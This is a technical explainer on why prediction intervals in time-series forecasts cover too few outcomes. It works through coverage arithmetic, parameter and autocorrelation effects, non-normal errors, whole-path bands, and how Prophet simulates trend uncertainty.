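# Why Prediction Intervals in Time-Series Forecasts Cover Too Little, and How Rolling-Origin Evaluation Shows It

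## Prediction intervals and what their coverage means

A time-series forecast estimates future values of a quantity measured repeatedly over time, such as a shop's daily sales or a country's monthly inflation. A single figure doesn't show how far off the forecast may be, so forecasters often add a prediction interval, a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. For example, a shop that forecasts 500 sales for next Friday with a 95% interval of 420 to 580 is claiming a 95% probability that actual sales will fall in that range.

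An interval's nominal coverage is its stated probability of containing the actual value. Empirical coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside their intervals. If 292 of a year's 365 daily values fell inside 95% intervals, empirical coverage was 80%, and the gap of 15 percentage points is under-coverage.

Studies usually find that prediction intervals cover too little. Chatfield (1998) reviewed the evidence in *Prediction Intervals* and concluded that they are generally too narrow. In *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a 2014 post on the blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman reported that when he and his co-authors checked exponential-smoothing models against data held back from the fitting, nominal 95% intervals covered only between 71% and 87% of the values. Taylor and Letham (2017), who created Facebook's widely used open-source forecasting tool Prophet, wrote in *Forecasting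 at Scale* that they did not expect its intervals "to have exact coverage".

### Origins, horizons and two kinds of error

The forecast origin, called the cutoff in Prophet, is the last date whose data the forecast may use. The horizon, written h, is the number of steps from the origin to the date being forecast. A forecast of sales on 30 June from data up to 1 June has a horizon of 29 days. Chatfield labels every forecast error with both its origin and its horizon, because errors grow with the horizon for nearly all methods. They grow because the errors from each step accumulate.

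A residual is the difference between an observation used to fit a model and the model's fitted value for it. An out-of-sample error is the difference between an observation and a forecast made without it. Fitting a model means choosing parameters that make the residuals small, which cannot be done for errors on observations that do not exist yet. Chatfield describes an experiment in which he and Julian Faraway fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers. The one-step errors on held-back data had about twice the standard deviation of the errors on the fitting data. The ratio was larger for networks with more parameters, which fitted the past better but forecast worse.

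### Prediction intervals are not confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average level of a series. Some authors have also used the name for prediction intervals, which is misleading because confidence intervals are much narrower. If an analyst has 100 observations of a series that scatters around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2 on either side of the estimate. The 95% prediction interval for the next value extends about 19.7 on either side, because it also includes the scatter of that value around the mean. With 10,000 observations, the confidence interval shrinks to about 0.2 on either side, but the prediction interval only narrows to about 19.6. Most future data will fall outside a confidence band around a fitted trend, so the band should not be read as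 a range for those data.

More data also helps a prediction interval less than it helps a confidence interval for a mean when the assumed shape of the errors is wrong. Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, point out that the central limit theorem typically makes the error of an estimated mean close to normal in large samples, but that no such theorem applies to the error in forecasting a single future value. If daily sales have a long right tail, the forecast errors can keep that tail no matter how many days of data are available.

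### The additive model

Taylor and Letham's example of a typical business series is the number of events that Facebook users created each day between 2013 and 2016. It has a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle, a dip around Christmas and New Year, a change of trend in its last six months and a few outliers. An additive model writes a series like this as a sum:

y(t) = trend(t) + seasonality(t) + event effects(t) + noise(t)

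The trend is the movement that does not repeat, and seasonality is the part that repeats with a fixed period. Event effects cover holidays and other dates that may fall on an irregular schedule. Noise is whatever remains, and Taylor and Letham assume that it is normally distributed. If seasonal swings grow in proportion to the level of the series, an analyst can take logarithms first, which turns the product of the components into a sum. Chatfield notes that a correct 95% interval for the logarithm is still a correct 95% interval after conversion back to the original units, although the point forecast becomes biased.

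Several families of model share this structure. Prophet fits the trend as a line or a saturating growth curve whose slope can change at certain dates, called changepoints. Its R manual, CRAN's *Automatic Forecasting Procedure* (2026), still describes it as an additive model with yearly, weekly and daily seasonality plus holiday effects. Additive exponential smoothing updates estimates of the level, slope and seasonal pattern after each observation, giving recent data the most weight. Structural time-series models let each component drift through small random shocks. Prophet's creators, Taylor and Letham, took their decomposition from work on these models by Andrew Harvey and Simon Peters. Prophet treats forecasting as curve-fitting, with time as the explanatory variable, while the other two model how each value depends on earlier ones. Taylor and Letham acknowledge that they gave up some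 inferential advantages to gain speed and flexibility.

Because the forecast is a sum, the errors in its terms add up too. The forecast can be wrong about the trend, the seasonal pattern and the size of an event, and noise adds further error. An interval that allows for noise alone has the right width only if the forecaster knows the other three terms exactly.

### How an understated error becomes lost coverage

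The textbook interval is

forecast ± z × σ(h)

where σ(h) is the standard deviation of the h-step forecast error and z comes from the normal distribution: 1.96 for a 95% interval, 1.28 for an 80% one. For simple exponential smoothing, which tracks only the level of a series, σ(h) equals σ(1) × √(1 + (h − 1)α²), where α is the weight on the latest observation. With α at 0.5, the interval thirteen steps ahead is twice as wide as the interval one step ahead. Prophet simulates many possible futures instead of using a formula, but the spread of those simulations does the same job as σ(h).

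According to Chatfield, the formula assumes that the point forecast is right on average, the errors are close to normal, and σ(h) is correct. The usual expressions for σ(h) assume that the model is true and its parameters are known, but in practice analysts substitute estimates for the parameters.

Suppose that the true errors are r times as spread out as the analyst assumed. The interval still reaches z assumed standard deviations either side of the forecast, but that is now only z/r true ones. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Then

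actual coverage = 2Φ(z/r) − 1

The table is this formula worked out for normal errors centred on the forecast. It is arithmetic, with no data behind it.

| True spread ÷ assumed spread (r) | Coverage of a "95%" interval | Coverage of an "80%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 1.25 | 88.3% | 69.5% |
| 1.5 | 80.9% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 47.8% |

If forecast errors are normal but twice as spread out as the model assumed, a 95% interval misses about one outcome in three instead of one in twenty. The doubling in Faraway and Chatfield's networks would therefore reduce coverage to about 67%. The formula can also be solved for the spread. If the errors were normal, Hyndman's coverage figures of 87% and 71% correspond to errors about 1.3 and 1.85 times as spread out as the models assumed.

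As a compromise, Chatfield recommends publishing 90% or perhaps 80% intervals to avoid the tails of the distribution, where outliers do the most damage. This is sensible for outliers but does little to help when σ(h) is understated. At r = 2, the 80% interval loses 32 percentage points of coverage and the 95% interval loses 28.

An off-centre forecast reduces coverage even when σ(h) is right. If the trend makes the forecast one standard deviation too high, a 95% interval covers about 83% of the values, and nearly all the misses fall below the interval.

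### Coverage on average and coverage in each situation

A forecaster who says "95%" usually means that about 95% of values will fall inside the intervals over a long run of forecasts. This average can hide low coverage in some periods. Suppose that one week in five has a promotion, and that a shop's forecast errors have a standard deviation three times as large in those weeks as in ordinary weeks. An interval of constant width can still reach 95% coverage overall if it extends about 3.5 ordinary-week standard deviations either side. It then contains 99.9% of the values in ordinary weeks but only about 75% in promotion weeks. The interval is wider than needed most of the time and too narrow in the weeks when a stock-out costs the most.

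Conditional coverage means that a 95% interval contains the actual value 95% of the time in each situation, for example in both promotion weeks and ordinary ones. This is a stronger claim than 95% coverage on average. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) criticized most of the literature for assuming constant error variance, even where this was plainly false, and for testing only average coverage. He developed a framework for testing conditional coverage and applied it to exchange-rate forecasts. Chatfield sums up the idea as intervals that are fairly narrow in stable times and wider in volatile ones.

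Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that some methods guarantee average coverage without any assumption about the distribution of the data, but that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual case without such an assumption. A forecaster who wants conditional coverage therefore has to assume something about how the errors vary, or settle for a weaker version, such as correct coverage within a few broad groups of cases.

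### Coverage of a whole future path

Most forecasts run over many steps, and the probability that a series stays inside all of its 95% intervals is less than 95%. A chart that joins twelve monthly intervals into a band can therefore mislead readers. Chatfield warns that the chance of at least one miss during the year is "(much) greater than five per cent".

The chance that at least one of H intervals misses depends on whether misses tend to occur together. If each interval covers with probability p and misses are independent, all H intervals cover with probability p^H. For six 95% intervals, *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts* (Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino, 2012) gives this probability as 73.5%. For twelve monthly intervals it is 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one miss in the year. But forecast errors are rarely independent. When movements in a series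 tend to persist, a value above the forecast this month makes one above it next month more likely, so misses are concentrated in fewer paths. If we don't know the pattern of dependence, we can say only that the probability that all H intervals cover lies between 1 − H(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p (Wolf and Wunderli). For the twelve months, that range is 40% to 95%.

Wolf and Wunderli measured the effect in simulations. They generated series of 100 observations, fitted a model to each, joined the 90% intervals for the following steps into a band, and counted how often the entire path stayed inside it. The table compares the results for two of their series with the figures for independent misses.

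| Steps ahead | Independent misses | Series that carries its movements forward | Series that tends to reverse at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53.1% | 72.9% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 28.2% | 62.5% | 39.3% |
| 24 | 8.0% | 49.5% | 17.8% |

Understated errors make this much worse because the shortfall compounds. If twelve independent 95% intervals each have an actual coverage of 81%, as when r = 1.5, all twelve would contain their actual values only about 8% of the time.

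A band meant to contain the whole path has to be wider than the separate intervals for each step. A crude method divides the permitted miss rate by the number of steps, so a 95% band over twelve months uses a 99.6% interval for each month, with z at about 2.87 instead of 1.96. This is safe but usually wider than necessary. Wolf and Wunderli simulate many futures, record the largest standardised error along each one, and set the width from the 90th percentile of those largest errors. At 24 steps, their band contained the whole path 89.6% of the time for the series that carries its movements forward and 88.7% for the one that reverses them. It was roughly 50% wider than the strung-together intervals in the first case and 70% wider in the second.

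The same method works over longer horizons when the largest errors are taken from past forecasts instead of simulations. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) reports that 90% bands for 96-step paths from four pretrained forecasting models covered the whole path between 88.3% and 90.2% of the time.

Step-by-step intervals can still be valid. Jordà and colleagues observe that if each 95% interval is correct for its own step, the expected share of misses along the path is 5%, and they suspect that many economists want this. Another option is to allow an occasional miss. For example, six independent 95% intervals contain at least five of the six values with probability 96.7%.

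Whether a forecast needs an interval for each step or a band for the whole path depends on the decision. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manufacturer who monitors a furnace minute by minute and needs only an interval for each minute, while a dam manager scheduling a week of water releases needs a band that holds for all seven days together. They also prove that the distributions for each step are not enough to answer questions about the whole path. For example, a risk manager who knows the distribution of returns on each of the next five days still cannot work out the chance of a large loss over the week without knowing whether bad days tend to follow one another.

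## Noise, seasonality and estimated parameters

On Hyndsight, Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty in a time-series forecast: the random error, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and the chance that the process behind the data will change. Most intervals account only for the random error. Prophet's default interval also accounts for future changes in the trend, but it treats the fitted slope, level and seasonal pattern as exact. The coverage lost by ignoring the uncertainty in these estimates depends on how much data the forecaster has, how far ahead the forecast reaches and whether the errors are independent.

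### How Prophet builds its default interval

Facebook's *prophet.stan* defines Prophet's model in Stan, a statistical modelling language. The model has five kinds of unknown: the initial slope of the trend, its level, the change of slope at each changepoint, the coefficients of the seasonal and holiday effects, and the standard deviation of the noise. Each has a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before fitting. Prophet first divides the series by its largest absolute value. On that scale, the default priors on the initial slope, the level and the seasonal coefficients are loose and hardly affect the fit, while the prior on changes of slope is much tighter.

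The code in Facebook's *R/prophet.R* then works as follows:

1. It finds the single most probable set of parameter values, given the data and the priors.
2. It extends the fitted trend to the forecast dates, adding randomly drawn changes of slope that resemble those in the past.
3. It adds the seasonal and holiday effects, using the fitted coefficients.
4. It draws noise for each date from a normal distribution with mean zero and the fitted standard deviation, independently of every other date.
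5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 1,000 simulated futures, then takes percentiles for each date. The default interval is an 80% one, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

With 1,000 draws, only 25 lie beyond each limit of a 95% interval, so the limits vary from run to run, typically by about 4% of the interval's half-width. This variation doesn't consistently make the intervals cover too little.

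Only steps 2 and 4 are random. All 1,000 futures share one level, one slope at the forecast origin, one weekly pattern, one yearly pattern and one noise standard deviation. Prophet's output includes lower and upper limits for the weekly and yearly effects, but by default both limits equal the estimate because they are percentiles of a single value. Facebook's programmers mention only trend uncertainty in their comment on the interval-width setting, but step 4 also adds noise, and Facebook's documentation lists both.

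A user can replace step 1 with full Bayesian sampling by setting the option `mcmc.samples` above zero. Stan then draws many sets of parameter values from the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set is given the data, and Prophet simulates futures from each set (five from each if Stan returns 200). The slope, level, seasonal coefficients and noise standard deviation now differ between futures, so uncertainty about them widens the interval. Facebook warns that this takes several minutes instead of several seconds. Sampling still relies on the model's other assumptions, including independent normal noise with one standard deviation, and measures parameter uncertainty correctly only if they hold.

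### Why residuals understate future errors

The noise standard deviation in step 4 comes from the residuals, and because its prior is loose, its most probable value is almost exactly their root mean square. This value is too small because fitting pulls the curve towards the observations, including their noise.

Suppose a forecaster has three years of monthly data with no trend and estimates the level for each calendar month by averaging its three past values. The three January values lie closer to their own average than to the true January level, so the residuals have on average only two-thirds of the noise variance σ². Next January's value will differ from the true level by its own noise, with variance σ², and the error in the estimated level adds σ²/3. The forecast error therefore has variance 4σ²/3, twice that of the residuals, and a 95% interval based on the residuals covers only about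 83% of new values.

For a model with p freely fitted coefficients and n observations with independent errors, the general approximations are

residual variance ≈ σ²(1 − p/n)

forecast error variance ≈ σ²(1 + p/n)

so forecast errors are √((n + p)/(n − p)) times as spread out as residuals. The second formula applies to dates where the curve is about as well determined as it was on average in the past. It is too low for a sloping trend extended far into the future. Statisticians can correct the first by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n, but Prophet's best-fit estimate makes no such correction.

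Estimating a model's coefficients lowers coverage only slightly when the data are plentiful and the errors are independent. Prophet's default yearly pattern has ten pairs of sine and cosine terms and its weekly pattern has three, so with a slope and a level there are 28 coefficients. With two years of daily data, forecast errors are only 1.04 times as spread out as residuals, and a 95% interval covers about 94% of outcomes. In *STAT 520*, a university forecasting course, Hitchcock uses a model of monthly temperatures in Dubuque with a noise standard deviation of 3.7 degrees. The model's forecast for June 1976 is 68.3 degrees, with a 95% interval from 61.05 to 75.55. He points out that this interval would be correct only if the coefficients were known exactly. But with three coefficients and twelve years of data, for example, allowing for errors in the coefficients would widen the interval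 by only about 1%.

Chatfield agrees that parameter error is usually a minor cause of under-coverage. Its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and it tends to matter less than a wrong model or outliers. He makes an exception for series shorter than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many parameters and the horizon is long. A simulation in Free Range Statistics' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) supports this view. It generated 10,000 series, estimated the parameters of a correctly specified model from the first 90 observations of each, and forecast the next ten. The 80% and 95% intervals covered only slightly less than they should.

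Errors in estimated parameters are too small to explain the doubling that Chatfield reports for neural networks on airline data. In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield fitted their models to monthly passenger totals from 1949 to 1959 and forecast each month of 1960 one step ahead. The best residual standard deviations, after the n − p correction, were around 10,000 passengers, while those of the test errors were typically about 20,000. In a network with 61 parameters, the test errors were about 4.5 times as spread out as the residuals. But a standard seasonal model with only two parameters also had test errors twice as spread out as its residuals, and errors in estimating two parameters could account for a gap of only about 1%.

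Growth in the series probably explains part of the doubling. Seasonal swings in passenger numbers were roughly proportional to the level of traffic. If the errors grew in the same way, they would have been larger in 1960 than in the average earlier year even with a perfect model. There were also only twelve test errors, so their standard deviation is uncertain by about 20%. Faraway and Chatfield attribute the general pattern to choosing the best of many fitted models and to changes in the series.

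### An error that repeats at every step

Parameter error does more damage when the forecast extends a trend. In a random walk with drift, each value equals the previous one plus a constant drift c and a random error:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + c + e(t)

The usual estimate of the drift, which *Introduction to Forecasting* derives from a line through the first and last observations, is their difference divided by n − 1. This is the average of n − 1 observed steps, so if the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the estimate has a variance of σ²/(n − 1). The forecast h steps ahead adds h times the estimated drift to the last observation. It misses both the h future random errors and h times the error in the drift:

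forecast error variance = hσ² + h²σ²/(n − 1)

The random errors partly cancel out, so their contribution to the standard deviation of the forecast error grows in proportion to √h. The drift error is the same at every step, so its contribution grows in proportion to h. The true variance of the forecast error is therefore 1 + h/(n − 1) times the variance calculated as if the drift were known exactly.

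With 50 observations and a horizon of 40, the analyst would assume a variance of 40σ². The true variance is σ²(40 + 40²/49), or about 72.7σ², so the 95% interval covers only about 85%. The table gives the same calculation for shorter horizons. The calculation assumes that the analyst knows σ exactly, so the whole loss of coverage comes from estimating the drift.

| Horizon | Assumed standard deviation | True standard deviation | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
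|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.01σ | 94.8% |
| 10 | 3.16σ | 3.47σ | 92.6% |
| 20 | 4.47σ | 5.31σ | 90.1% |
| 40 | 6.32σ | 8.52σ | 85.4% |

Hyndman simulated such a series on his blog, with 50 observations, an average step of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 4. He compared two functions from the same R package, `Arima`, which leaves out the error in estimating the drift, and `rwf`, which includes it. With σ = 4, the 95% interval at 40 steps should extend about 67 on either side of the forecast, but it extends only about 50 if the drift error is left out. The simulation on Free Range Statistics did not include this error because its model had no drift term.

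Prophet's trend is a fitted line, not a random walk, but an error in its slope still causes a forecast error that grows with the horizon. By default, Prophet allows changes of slope only in the first 80% of the history, so with two years of daily data the last 146 days share one slope. If an analyst fits a straight line to those days alone and extends it for a year, errors in the line add about 0.75σ² to the forecast variance at the end of that year, assuming independent noise. An interval that allows only for noise then covers about 86%. Prophet does better because the earlier data also help determine its slope. Its simulated changes of slope may also cover part of the gap, although they represent future changes, not errors in the current slope.

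### When errors depend on one another

Real residuals often persist, so that a day above the fitted curve tends to come before another day above it. Prophet's curve-fitting does not model this dependence. A simple description of persistent noise is

noise(t) = φ × noise(t − 1) + new random error

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one day's noise and the next.

Correlation between errors does not necessarily lower average coverage. The probability that an interval for 30 June covers the actual value depends only on the distribution of that day's error. If that error is normal with standard deviation σ and the interval extends 1.96σ either side, its coverage is 95% whatever the value of φ. But correlation makes misses come in runs. With φ at 0.8, a miss one day raises the probability of a miss the next day from 5% to about 44%, so one 30-day forecast may have no misses and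 another may have ten.

The latest residual also predicts the next error, but Prophet does not use it. If today's value is two standard deviations above the curve and φ is 0.8, tomorrow's value is likely to be about 1.6 standard deviations above it. A 95% interval centred on the curve then has only about a 73% chance of containing tomorrow's value. When today's value is close to the curve, the interval is almost certain to contain tomorrow's value and is wider than it needs to be.

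Average coverage does fall once the forecaster has to estimate the curve from correlated data. For estimating an average, n such observations are worth only about

n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. Two years of daily data are worth about 243 independent observations when φ is 0.5 and about 81 when it is 0.8. The slope of a trend loses precision in the same proportion, and the yearly pattern loses nearly as much, because both depend on slow movements that persistent noise can imitate. The weekly pattern suffers little, since it depends on comparisons between neighbouring days.

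The 28 coefficients fitted to two years of daily data absorb about 4% of the noise variance when the noise is independent. When the noise is autocorrelated with φ at 0.8, they absorb roughly 23%, because the flexible yearly curve follows slow movements in the noise. This shrinks the residuals and adds error to the forecast. Forecast errors become about 1.27 times as spread out as residuals, and a 95% interval covers about 88% instead of 94%. Autocorrelation also makes the estimated slope less precise. For the straight line fitted to 146 days, a φ of only 0.5 triples the variance added by estimation error, to about 2.2σ², and coverage after a year falls from 86% to 72%.

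Full Bayesian sampling would recover only part of this. Prophet's model assumes independent noise, so sampling treats 730 correlated days as 730 independent observations. With φ at 0.8, the estimated uncertainty in the level and slope would be about a third of the true figure.

Short histories make the problem worse. Taylor and Letham show a forecast of Facebook event creation from one year of data, in which Prophet slightly overfitted the yearly pattern. One year of data is not enough to distinguish a yearly dip from a one-time dip. Prophet's current code turns yearly seasonality off by default when the history covers less than 730 days. With 730 days, each date in the yearly cycle has still appeared only twice.

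### Skewed errors, heavy tails and changing variance

Prophet models noise as normally distributed, but real errors can be skewed, with larger misses on one side, or heavy-tailed, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. Chatfield notes that skewness is especially common in annual economic series that cannot fall below zero and grow steadily. An additive model fitted to such a series tends to leave residuals with a long right tail. He also cites a 1971 study in which Williams and Goodman found that forecast errors for the number of business telephone lines were closer to a gamma distribution, which can be strongly skewed, than to a normal one. Occasional outliers can produce heavy tails.

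The table gives the coverage of normal-based intervals when the errors are not normal but the analyst knows their mean and standard deviation exactly. The skewed case is an exponential distribution, a type of gamma distribution, shifted to have mean zero. The heavy-tailed case is Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Shape of the errors | "80%" interval | "95%" interval | "99%" interval |
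|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Skewed to the right | 89.8% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| Heavy-tailed | 88.7% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

The 95% intervals hardly change, the 80% intervals cover too much, and the 99% intervals miss two to three times as often as they should. In the skewed case, every miss lies above the upper limit, which the table does not show. A shop that stocks up to the top of its 95% interval would therefore run out about 5.2% of the time, rather than the 2.5% it expects.

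The shape of the error distribution alone is a poor explanation for the 71% to 87% coverage that Hyndman and his colleagues measured for 95% intervals. Vysochanskij and Petunin proved that, for any distribution with a single peak, at most 4/(9k²) of the values lie more than k standard deviations from the mean when k is above about 1.63. At k = 1.96 this is 11.6%, so an interval centred on the mean and based on the correct standard deviation covers at least 88.4%. If coverage is lower than that and the errors have a single peak, the forecast must be off-centre or the estimated standard deviation too small.

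A small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution can easily produce a standard deviation that is too small, because much of the variance comes from rare extreme values and a short history may contain none. If the history does contain one, the estimate may be too large and the intervals too wide. Chatfield notes that an outlier close to the forecast origin can have a disproportionate effect on both the point forecast and the interval.

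Prophet fits one noise standard deviation to the whole history, so when the variance changes, its intervals are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones. If the noise has been growing, its intervals for future dates are too narrow on average. Suppose a series has doubled at a steady pace over its history and its noise has grown in proportion. The noise standard deviation at the forecast origin is then about 1.3 times the fitted value, and a 95% interval covers about 87% of outcomes on the first day. Coverage falls further if growth continues.

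Prophet has a multiplicative mode for series whose seasonal swings grow with the trend. This mode scales the seasonal effects, but the code still adds noise with a constant standard deviation, so it does not handle noise that grows with the level of the series. If the noise is proportional to the level, fitting the model to the logarithm of the series solves this, because a constant spread in the logarithm corresponds to a constant percentage spread in the original units.

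## The simulated trend

Prophet simulates noise with the same spread on every date, so its default interval widens with the horizon only because the simulated trend changes slope at random. Facebook describes future trend changes as the biggest source of uncertainty in the forecast. If the simulated changes are smaller than the real ones, the interval is too narrow, by an amount that grows with the horizon.

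### How Prophet fits a trend that bends

Prophet divides the series by its largest absolute value and rescales time so that the history runs from 0 to 1. A slope of 0.5 therefore means that the trend rises by half that largest value over a period as long as the history. For a shop with two years of data and a record of 1,000 sales in one day, that is a rise of 250 daily sales per year.

The fitted trend is a line that can bend at each changepoint:

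trend(t) = m + k × t + the sum of δⱼ × (t − sⱼ) over all changepoints sⱼ before t

Here m is the starting level, k is the initial slope and δⱼ is the change of slope at date sⱼ. The term for each changepoint starts at zero, so the trend bends at sⱼ without jumping.

By default, Facebook's R code spaces 25 candidate changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the history. With 730 days of data, there is a candidate about every 23 days until day 584. Taylor and Letham often use about one candidate per month when the history covers several years.

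Most candidates should turn out not to be real changes of slope, so Prophet gives each δⱼ a Laplace prior. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, with density

exp(−|δ|/τ) / (2τ)

The average absolute size of a change under this prior is τ, which is 0.05 by default. For a given noise standard deviation σ, and leaving aside the looser priors, the most probable trend is the one that minimises

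(sum of squared residuals) / (2σ²) + (sum of |δⱼ|) / τ

With τ at 0.05, the second term adds a penalty of 20 for each unit of slope change. Even a tiny change has to improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds, or δⱼ stays at zero. A squared penalty would be almost zero for tiny changes and would leave small changes at nearly every candidate. Facebook's *Trend Changepoints* plots the 25 fitted changes for an example series, and most of the candidates go unused.

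The penalty also shrinks the changes that remain. If a single candidate lies halfway through a history of n observations, the prior reduces its fitted change by about

192σ² / (nτ)

assuming independent noise and no seasonal pattern. With σ at 0.05 and five years of daily data, the reduction is a negligible 0.005. With 60 monthly values and the same noise, it is 0.16, so any smaller change disappears from the fitted trend. This matters for the interval because Prophet uses the fitted changes to decide how large future ones will be.

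### From past changes to future ones

Facebook's code builds each simulated future as follows, where S is the number of candidate changepoints and H is the horizon as a fraction of the length of the history.

1. It draws the number of new changes from a Poisson distribution with mean S × H. This distribution describes counts of events that happen independently at a constant average rate.
2. It scatters these changes at random over the forecast period.
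3. It calculates λ, the average of |δⱼ| over all S candidates, and draws the size of each new change from a Laplace distribution with mean zero and scale λ.
4. It extends the trend from the forecast origin, bending it at each new change.

With 25 candidates and two years of data, the simulated trend bends about once every 29 days. Upward and downward bends are equally likely, so the point forecast continues the last fitted slope.

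Taylor and Letham call it a fairly strong assumption that the trend will keep changing as often and by as much as it did in the past, so they do not expect exact coverage. Facebook's documentation says the assumption is probably untrue.

The steps above lead to a formula for the width of the interval. A change of size δ that happens at time u after the origin has H − u left to act, so it moves the trend at the horizon by δ × (H − u). A Laplace distribution with scale λ has variance 2λ², so the movement has variance 2λ²(H − u)². Changes arrive at a rate of S per unit of time, and adding up their contributions from the origin to the horizon gives

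trend variance = ∫₀ᴴ S × 2λ² × (H − u)² du = (2/3)Sλ²H³

total forecast variance = σ² + (2/3)Sλ²H³

With two years of history and S = 25, λ = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, the trend variance three months ahead (H = 1/8) is 0.0013 and the noise variance is 0.0025, so the total standard deviation is about 0.062. Six months ahead (H = 1/4), it is about 0.114. A λ of 0.2 describes a very changeable trend, with changes four times as large on average as the default prior implies. If λ is 0.05, the standard deviation six months ahead is only 0.056, barely more than the 0.05 from noise alone.

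The formula gives the exact variance of the simulation, but the simulated trend is not normally distributed at short horizons. With two years of history, about a third of the simulated futures have no change of slope in the first month. The percentiles can therefore differ slightly from those of a normal distribution with the same variance.

The formula also applies only to Prophet's default linear trend. If the user chooses a flat trend, the code simulates no trend uncertainty, and the interval has the same width at every horizon. If the user chooses saturating growth, the trend levels off at a capacity that the user supplies, such as the size of the market, and Prophet treats this capacity as known. Close to saturation, changes in the growth rate hardly move the curve, so the interval allows for little more than noise. If the user has set the capacity too high by 10% of the series' largest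 value and σ is 0.05, the forecast is two standard deviations too high, and a 95% interval covers only about 48% of values.

### Why the interval widens slowly at first

The trend variance in Prophet's simulation grows with the cube of the horizon, so it is tiny for the first few weeks. The simulation applies random shocks only to the slope, and a change of slope takes time to move the level. In the model behind exponential smoothing, each random error permanently moves the level by a fraction α of the error, so the forecast variance grows linearly from the first step. Chatfield gives the variance at horizon h as σ² × [1 + (h − 1)α²], where σ² is the variance one step ahead.

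The table compares the two for 730 days of history, with σ = 0.05 and 25 candidates for Prophet and α = 0.2 for exponential smoothing. Each figure is the standard deviation of the forecast error divided by σ.

| Days ahead | Exponential smoothing | Prophet, λ = 0.05 | Prophet, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 91 | 2.14 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| 182 | 2.87 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| 365 | 3.94 | 1.76 | 5.86 |

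After a month, the exponential-smoothing interval is 47% wider than it was on the first day, but Prophet's has hardly widened. Even with a very changeable trend, Prophet's interval takes about eight months to catch up, and from then on it widens much faster.

If the level of a series drifts as exponential smoothing assumes, Prophet's interval is too narrow in the early weeks. With λ at 0.2, a 95% interval 30 days ahead would cover about 82% of values, assuming that Prophet's curve starts at the right level and its σ equals the one-step error. In practice, some of the past drift ends up in Prophet's residuals because a trend with a few bends can't follow it. This increases the fitted σ and widens the interval at every horizon, including the first day, when the extra width isn't needed.

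Structural time-series models can include both kinds of shock. Tim Radtke built one in Minimize Regret's *Rediscovering Bayesian Structural Time Series* (2020), after trying to work out how to extend a flexible trend curve into the future. In his model, the level moves at each step by the current slope plus a random shock with standard deviation σ_level, and the slope itself takes a random shock with standard deviation σ_slope. With observation noise σ, and with the current level and slope known, the forecast variance h steps ahead is

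σ² + hσ²_level + σ²_slope × h(h − 1)(2h − 1)/6

For large h, the last term is close to σ²_slope × h³/3, so it grows with the cube of h, as in Prophet. Radtke points out that the two models treat changes of slope in much the same way, except that Prophet draws them from a Laplace distribution at occasional dates and his model draws them from a normal distribution at every step. Prophet has no counterpart to the middle term, which accounts for most of the interval's growth at short horizons when the level drifts.

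The drawback of including level shocks is that the forecaster has to estimate their size. Radtke tested his model on 40 simulated observations with a level shock of 0.06 and observation noise of about 10. The model's 95% range for the level shock ran from 0.03 to 2.12. Ten steps ahead, a shock at the top of that range would add about half as much variance as the observation noise, while one at the bottom would add almost none.

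### How averaging dilutes a rare large change

Prophet calculates λ by averaging over all the candidates, including those where the slope did not change. Suppose the shop's slope changed once in two years, by 0.5, and Prophet fitted this change correctly and left the other 24 candidates at zero. Then λ is 0.5/25 = 0.02, and the simulated future contains about 25 small changes every two years instead of one large one. Many small changes in random directions mostly cancel out, so they move the trend much less than a single large change.

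The loss can be calculated in general. Suppose that K of the S candidates had changes of size D, up or down, and the rest had none. Then λ = KD/S, and the simulated trend variance is

(2/3) × S × (KD/S)² × H³ = (2/3)K²D²H³/S

If the future instead repeats the past, with K changes of size D arriving at random over each period as long as the history, the trend variance is

(1/3)KD²H³

The simulated variance is therefore 2K/S of what the history showed.

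| Candidates with a change (K of 25) | Simulated variance ÷ variance shown by the history | Same ratio for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% |
| 3 | 24% | 49% |
| 6 | 48% | 69% |
| 12 | 96% | 98% |
| 25 | 200% | 141% |

These figures are calculated from the code, not measured on forecasts. They assume that the fitted changes are the true ones and are all the same size, that future changes are equally likely to be up or down, and that changes keep occurring at the same rate. Fitted trends usually also contain a few small changes, which raise λ slightly. For example, if one candidate has a change of 0.5, four have changes of 0.1 and the rest have none, the simulated standard deviation is 47% of the historical one.

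The method would be correct if the sizes of all 25 changes followed a Laplace distribution, because λ would then describe large and small changes together. But Prophet's most probable estimate sets most of the changes to zero, so the fitted sizes don't look like draws from the Laplace prior. Full Bayesian sampling reduces the dilution because the sampled changes are never exactly zero, so their average size is larger.

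Taylor and Letham's talk slides, *Prophet*, describe a different rule, in which the rate of future changes depends on how many changepoints the fit selected. The R code uses the number of candidates instead. Under the rule on the slides, the shop example would have one simulated change every two years, with λ at 0.5. The simulated variance would then be twice the historical variance, instead of 8% of it, because a Laplace distribution has twice the variance of changes that all have its average size.

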